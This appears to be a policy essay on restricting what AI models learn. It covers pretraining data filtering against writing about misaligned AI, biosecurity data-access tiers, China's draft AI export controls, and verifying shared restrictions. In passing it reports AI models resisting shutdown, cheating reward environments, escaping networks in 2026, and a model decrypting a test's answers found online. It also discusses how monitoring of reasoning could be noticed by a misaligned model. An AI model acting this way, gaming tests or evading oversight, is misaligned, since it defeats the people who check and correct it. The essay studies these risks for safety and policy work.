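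Suppose ten widely used models each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a disaster by their own conduct. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then 9.6%. If one developer halves the risk from its model, the total falls to 9.1%, and if all ten do so, it falls to 4.9%. Each developer that does this lowers the total, but one acting alone leaves the threat from AI in general almost as high as before.

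Competitors also have less reason to refuse this kind of filtering, because buyers may pay for hacking skill but few want a model that resists being switched off. Examples of AI behaving well are particularly easy to share, and OpenAI could test Tice's documents because the researchers had published them. A rival might still skip the filtering because it is a nuisance, or because its customers want a model that knows about AI.

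The main exception is deliberate sabotage. Anyone who has the weights of a filtered model can fine-tune it on bad advice and make it behave badly, as Tice and colleagues did. This would not affect the developer's own copy, so the protection is more secure for a company that runs its own model than for the public.

### What a filtered model could still work out

A capable model might work out the missing ideas without reading them. Tice and colleagues designed the misaligned answers to be useful for many different goals. An AI can't finish any task once it has been switched off, and a good planner can see that without stories about AI. Filtering might stop a model from expecting AIs to resist shutdown, but it can't stop a capable model from recognizing that resisting would help it reach its goal.

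Filtering the pretraining data would also leave other causes of misconduct in place, such as the training environments in which Anthropic's models could earn rewards by cheating.

A model with web access can look up whatever the filter removed. This is a bigger problem for filters meant to withhold knowledge than for filters meant to shape behavior, since reading one story about a treacherous robot is unlikely to have the same effect as training on thousands. But Tice's questions each described a single short situation, so they didn't test how a filtered model would behave after hours of browsing.

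Tice and colleagues still recommend considering a narrower kind of filtering, which would remove detailed accounts of how developers monitor models. Developers often do this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and knowing the details could help a misaligned model notice when someone is watching. Public reports on how models escaped in 2026 could do the same, and they will end up in the training data of later models unless developers remove them. Web access is a more serious problem for this filtering than for the broader kind, because a model could look these documents up. However, it would have to search for them, and its operators might notice the search.

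### Knowledge that safety researchers need

Tice's filter removed documents that mentioned leading AI companies, safety organisations or common terms in machine learning. The filtered model scored only one point lower on average than the unfiltered model on seven general tests, but none of the tests was about AI. A model that has read almost nothing about language models would be a poor assistant to anyone who builds or studies them, including researchers who want help finding deception in other models.

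A model trained without this writing might also be worse at recognising its own misconduct. Tice and colleagues think their filtered model had probably not learned why deception by an AI is harmful. Its answers on a personality test were closer to random than the unfiltered model's, which they took as a sign that it had learned little about how an AI should behave.

A developer could keep two versions of the model and give the better-informed one to safety researchers, but would then have to protect people from the version more likely to misbehave. Removing only detailed accounts of tests and monitoring would sacrifice less, but it would leave in most of the stories about hostile AIs, so it wouldn't change the model's expectations about AIs much.

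### Whether small models are a guide to large ones

Tice's models were far less capable than the leading ones of 2026. They answered multiple-choice questions and couldn't carry out long tasks, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning. The researchers trained only one model on each mixture of data, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

The effect may be stronger or weaker in larger models. OpenAI's larger model showed smaller differences on the same questions. In Tice's experiment, general stories about virtuous AIs worked much less well than documents about specific dilemmas, perhaps because the models were too small to apply the stories' lesson to other situations. Anthropic got good results from such stories with far more capable models.

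Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short moral reflections, written in the voice of a well-behaved assistant, into about a tenth of the training documents. Models that saw these reflections from the start chose risky actions in moral dilemmas less often than models that saw them only near the end of training. The advantage was about 4 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points for one with 3 billion, which also trained on five times as much text. Tice and colleagues had found that late additions worked nearly as well as early ones. If Minder and colleagues are right about larger models, a developer can't rely on correcting a finished model's values with a few good documents.

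Minder's comparison also included a model trained on filtered data, but the filter targeted harmful text in general rather than writing about AI. Without the reflections, that model showed no comparable improvement on the dilemmas.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) relays a worry about models much more capable than today's. Current assistants can draw on plenty of text about helpful software, but writing about superhuman AI is far more negative. A future model that came to regard itself as superhuman might start to follow the negative examples instead. Tests on present models could then miss the problem, and a developer would have to choose the training data before such a model existed.

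## Rules that would bind every builder

When one builder restricts its AI's information, somebody else can often supply what is missing. Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at things DeepSeek's model could already do, and safety researchers gave Evo 2 some of the virus genomes that its developers had left out. The natural response is to restrict the others too. A government could control hazardous information before any builder gets it, or control where finished models go. The leading builders could also all accept the same restriction.

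### Grading virus data by hazard

In February 2026, biosecurity researchers proposed in *Science* that governments restrict access to a small amount of especially hazardous biological data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by an overlapping team, sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels.

| Level | Data | Main condition for access |
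|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost all biological data | None |
| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | A managed account |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Verified identity |
| 3 | What makes viruses that infect humans transmissible, virulent or resistant to immunity and medicines | Approval of the intended use |
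| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are worse than the natural ones | Screening in advance |

The upper levels mostly concern functional data, which are measurements of what a virus does. A table showing how each mutation changes a virus's ability to infect human cells is functional data, but a list of its genes is not. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, who worked on both papers, guessed in *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that about 99% of biological data would stay at level 0, though nobody has counted.

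Researchers would use data from levels 3 and 4 inside a "trusted research environment", a secure computer that holds the data. They would send their code to it, and only checked results could leave. They could train models there, but they could not take away the weights of any model trained on the most hazardous data. Without that rule, one approved user could publish a model that had learned what the scheme was meant to withhold.

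Many American rules on risky research bind only institutions that take government money. Bloomfield and colleagues want their proposed rules to bind private companies too. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, and the scientist in charge of a project would classify its data before collecting any.

Data keepers could detect a breach from access logs, unusual downloads or decoy records that no honest user would need. They might also trace a leak with a hidden watermark, but Bloomfield and colleagues concede that watermarks are hard to preserve when people edit the data or use them in a laboratory. These methods work only for data that somebody has declared. A company that never declared its data would leave no log, and Pannu says outsiders know much less about private research than about government-funded work.

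### Why the rules cover only new data

Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that nobody can recall hazardous data once they are on the open web. Existing law does little to keep such data from being posted there. EBRC (2026), an American engineering biology consortium, notes that federal rules on the most dangerous pathogens govern who may possess the organisms but not who may read their genetic sequences, many of which are in GenBank, a public database.

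Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose to control only newly created data. Their rules would not have prevented outsiders from retraining Evo 2 on public virus sequences. The rules could still block access to data linking a virus's sequence to how easily it spreads, which a person with bad intentions would want next.

Functional data are easier to control than text because producing them takes a laboratory, money and expertise, which few people have. Pannu thinks levels 3 and 4 would affect perhaps a few dozen laboratories or fewer. Anyone with a computer can write about hacking, so a similar rule for hacking data would have to cover everyone who publishes software or describes a flaw in it.

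Having few producers also makes a leak less damaging. Suppose thirty laboratories each have a 1% chance per year of leaking their data. The chance of at least one leak within five years is 78%, but if each laboratory holds different data, only about 5% of the data will have leaked by then, on average. The risk is much greater for a secret that all thirty share, as in the unilateralist's curse. It is also greater if the laboratories move everything into one research environment, where a single theft could expose all of it.

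The protection lasts until somebody repeats the experiments. Repeating them would probably take much longer than copying a file, though cheaper laboratory automation would shorten the time.

If the scheme works, it will also keep attackers from retraining an open-weight model on the data its developer left out. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that developers could then release biological models openly with less worry.

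The scheme that Bloomfield and colleagues propose assumes that a model needs functional data to learn dangerous functions, and they admit this may be wrong. Some models already predict a virus's fitness from sequences alone. If larger models can predict transmissibility from the sequences in GenBank, restricting new measurements will achieve little, and Bloomfield and colleagues say they would have to revise the scheme's levels.

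AI agents may also defeat weaker forms of protection. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, cited Anthropic's report that its model Claude Opus 4.6, stuck on a test question, found the test's encrypted answers online and worked out how to decrypt them. Laboratories would therefore be unwise to post hazardous data publicly with only light obfuscation to protect it.

An American law doesn't bind other countries, and data published in one country are available everywhere. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the scheme can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Pannu is fairly hopeful that they will. She argues that a pandemic virus is a poor weapon for a state, which could hardly vaccinate its own population first without anyone noticing. In her view, China and the United States therefore both benefit if terrorists can't get the data.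 This shared interest makes agreement more likely, but countries would still be tempted to attract research by having looser rules.

### The cost to science

The most serious objection is that the rules could slow the response to an epidemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) argues that this exemption would be hardest to use in the first weeks, when it matters most. Chinese scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates well before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that work might have fallen under level 3 or 4 of the proposed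 scheme, and a panel would have had to decide whether to lift the restrictions before anybody knew how serious the outbreak was.

Governments could solve part of this problem by having the exemption take effect automatically, for instance once doctors confirm a few cases of an unknown respiratory virus. This would sometimes release data on a virus that then disappears, but a delay in a real pandemic would be much worse.

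An exemption limited to the new pathogen would still be too narrow. Pannu notes that vaccine designers knew to target the coronavirus's spike protein because other scientists had spent years studying the related virus that causes SARS. The exemption would not have covered data on that older virus. Approved researchers could still have used the data, so the restriction would mainly have affected the many people who entered the field in a hurry in early 2020.

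Paperwork would hinder ordinary research. The US National Institutes of Health already screens requests for human genetic data, and its committees can take months. Scientists complain that some decisions seem arbitrary, and they have little chance to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed deadlines and an independent appeal. They also want Congress to fund a shared research environment, because small laboratories could not afford their own with enough computing power to train AI.

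Researchers can do a lot of good science under controlled access. UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical data on 500,000 people under a single access system, has supported more than 18,000 published papers, according to EBRC. That record suggests that access controls need not burden researchers too heavily, but UK Biobank's controls protect participants' privacy and were not designed to stop someone from building a weapon.

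Academic promotion is another obstacle. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), which discusses a separate proposal to restrict access to biological AI tools, warns that promotion committees have only recently learned to reward scientists for releasing software openly. Few would give the same credit for a carefully restricted release. Scientists who restrict access to their data would presumably face the same problem. A law would at least put every competing scientist at the same disadvantage, rather than only the conscientious ones who joined a voluntary scheme.

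### China's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The commerce ministry said that terrorists or other hostile groups could use AI that writes and alters malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, defence or government systems. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reprinted the ministry's explanation in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

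The draft would ban exports of such tools if they meet certain technical thresholds. Companies would need a licence to export AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, which defenders also use. They would also need one for the core technology of the largest or best models, including the weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would qualify in any of three ways:

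- its training used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as overall performance, usage or safety

No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that amount. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had passed the second threshold, but developers could stay below it by building a slightly smaller model. The third threshold is vague because the draft doesn't name a ranking and the existing rankings disagree.

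These rules would restrict the spread of capable AI from China. They would set no limits on what an AI may learn, and would affect the information it gets only through what developers remove to comply.

Some developers do seem to be removing information. Moonshot filtered hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Ding and Anderson link this and similar measures at other companies to the draft. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told them that such filtering is imperfect but "a good balance between cost and effectiveness". The weakness of Moonshot's measure was that attackers could use DeepSeek's model instead. A rule that also applied to DeepSeek would address this, but only for future Chinese models.

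The draft also contains a more direct incentive to leave data out. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Chinese law firm JT&N, the draft would ban the export of models trained on "core data" and require a licence for those trained on "important data". A developer could avoid the licence if important data made up no more than 0.1% of the total and several other conditions were met, or if the important data were lawfully public. But these categories protect Chinese secrets and have little to do with how dangerous an AI is. For example, unpublished economic statistics might fall under them, but a public manual on writing malware would not.

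### What the draft leaves out

Foreign customers could still use a restricted model over the internet, because the ministry does not regard that as exporting the technology. This distinction is sensible for preventing misuse, because the developer keeps the weights and can watch what customers do and block them.

The treatment of open-weight models is harder to defend on safety grounds. The ministry promises automatic licences for open-source releases, so a company could publish a world-leading model for anyone to download almost as soon as it had reported the release. The automatic licence presumably wouldn't cover the banned attack tools. The ministry also proposes to exempt any technology that is already public.

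ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to release large models before the rules become final. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 2.8 trillion parameters, while the ministries were still collecting comments on the draft. The model would be exempt, though there is no sign that Moonshot released it early because of the draft.

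One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the final list appears, companies must register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and must judge for themselves whether theirs is among them. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a statement by a Chinese state media account that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered and completed open-source releases and foreign licensing within a week. Through registration, the government learns who is exporting what, but the requirement evidently didn't delay these two companies for long.

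Analysts disagree about how much safety motivates the limits. According to ChinaTalk, those on leading models mainly protect intellectual property, and those on hacking tools mainly protect state security. Charles Li of TeamT5, a company that tracks hacking in Asia, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees hacking ability as a strategic asset. If he is right, the government may be content to let Chinese models get better at hacking as long as they stay in China. The general threat would then fall by less than the number of banned exports suggests.

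The public could comment on the rules until 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still calls them a proposal, but it also describes the comment period as still open, so it is weak evidence of their status in December. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), dated 20 November, reports that the scope of both the controls and the registration duty was still unsettled.

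Like China, the United States has tried to control who gets capable models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its most powerful models, and later lifted the restriction, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Neither country's measure required developers to train less dangerous models.

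### Slowing down together

A restriction shared by all the leading builders would keep the careful builder from losing its lead, which export rules do not do. In the earlier example of a race, the careful builder's AI carried a 10% risk of catastrophe and the careless builder's carried 30%, for a total risk of 14%. Suppose a restriction halves the risk from any AI it applies to. If only the careful builder adopts it and falls back as a result, the careless builder's chance of being first rises from 20% to 40%, and the total risk rises to 15%. If both builders adopt it and neither gains ground, the total falls to 7%.

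If the careless builder only pretends to adopt the restriction, the total is 15% again, and the careful builder may not find out until it is too late. An agreement that nobody can check could therefore do more harm than no agreement, because it might lead careful builders to accept a restriction they would otherwise have rejected.

A ban on internet access during advanced training would be a good first restriction for all developers to adopt together. OpenAI has already adopted one. Customers lose nothing directly, and after the escapes of summer 2026 every large developer has some reason to want it. A shared halt to training would allow time for more kinds of preparation, but developers would lose far more from it and so have a stronger motive to cheat.

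Governments could impose either measure if the builders did not agree. The American government seems unlikely to do so at present. Axios describes the Trump administration's AI policy as "move fast", and the White House's Genesis Mission aims to train AI on very large scientific datasets, which is close to the opposite of withholding information. KSL reports that China and the United States have made progress on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Either country could use such a system to warn the other that its own AI had escaped, but the system would not stop either one from connecting an AI to the internet.

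### Checking that the others comply

Inspectors could check a ban on internet access by examining the network and trying to get out of it, as OpenAI did with teams of AI agents. But a connection may be open only briefly. Anthropic took about three months to discover the first of its own incidents, even with complete access to its records. Inspectors would need continuous logs that the company could not alter, and someone would have to read them.

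Inspectors would find it harder to verify that a company had left certain information out of a model's training data. A leading model learns from far more text than inspectors could read, and companies keep their data secret for commercial reasons. Inspectors could test the finished model instead, but a model that has learned something and been trained to hide it may give the same wrong answers as one that never learned it.

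The biology experiments by O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether a developer kept knowledge out of a model or only suppressed it. A little training on Wikipedia articles brought back suppressed knowledge, but not knowledge that a filter had kept out. An inspector with access to the weights could run the same test. If a model suddenly became good at biology after training on articles about unrelated subjects, its developer had probably only suppressed the knowledge. If the model didn't improve, that would be weaker evidence that the knowledge was missing, because the inspector might have chosen the wrong articles or asked the wrong questions. Evo 2's developers, for example, overlooked some of what the model had learned about the excluded viruses.

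A company could also show inspectors a filtered model and keep an unfiltered one. Honest companies have a reason to make both, since comparing them is the best way to measure a filter's effects. Moonshot had an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro for this purpose. A shared rule would have to specify who may train such a version, where they must keep it and when they must delete it.

For large models, inspectors could look for computing power instead of data. China's proposed threshold of 10^26 operations also appears in a California law and a 2023 American executive order, so regulators in both countries have worked with the same measure. A rule based on it would bind American builders sooner, because Chinese companies have less computing power. This difference might make it hard for the two governments to agree.

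Such a rule would also miss anyone who makes small changes to an existing model. Training a system the size of the leading ones takes many chips, which are hard to hide, but retraining Evo 2 on virus genomes took only one chip. Inspectors are unlikely to notice work on that scale, so a shared restriction on open-weight models depends on keeping the excluded data out of reach.
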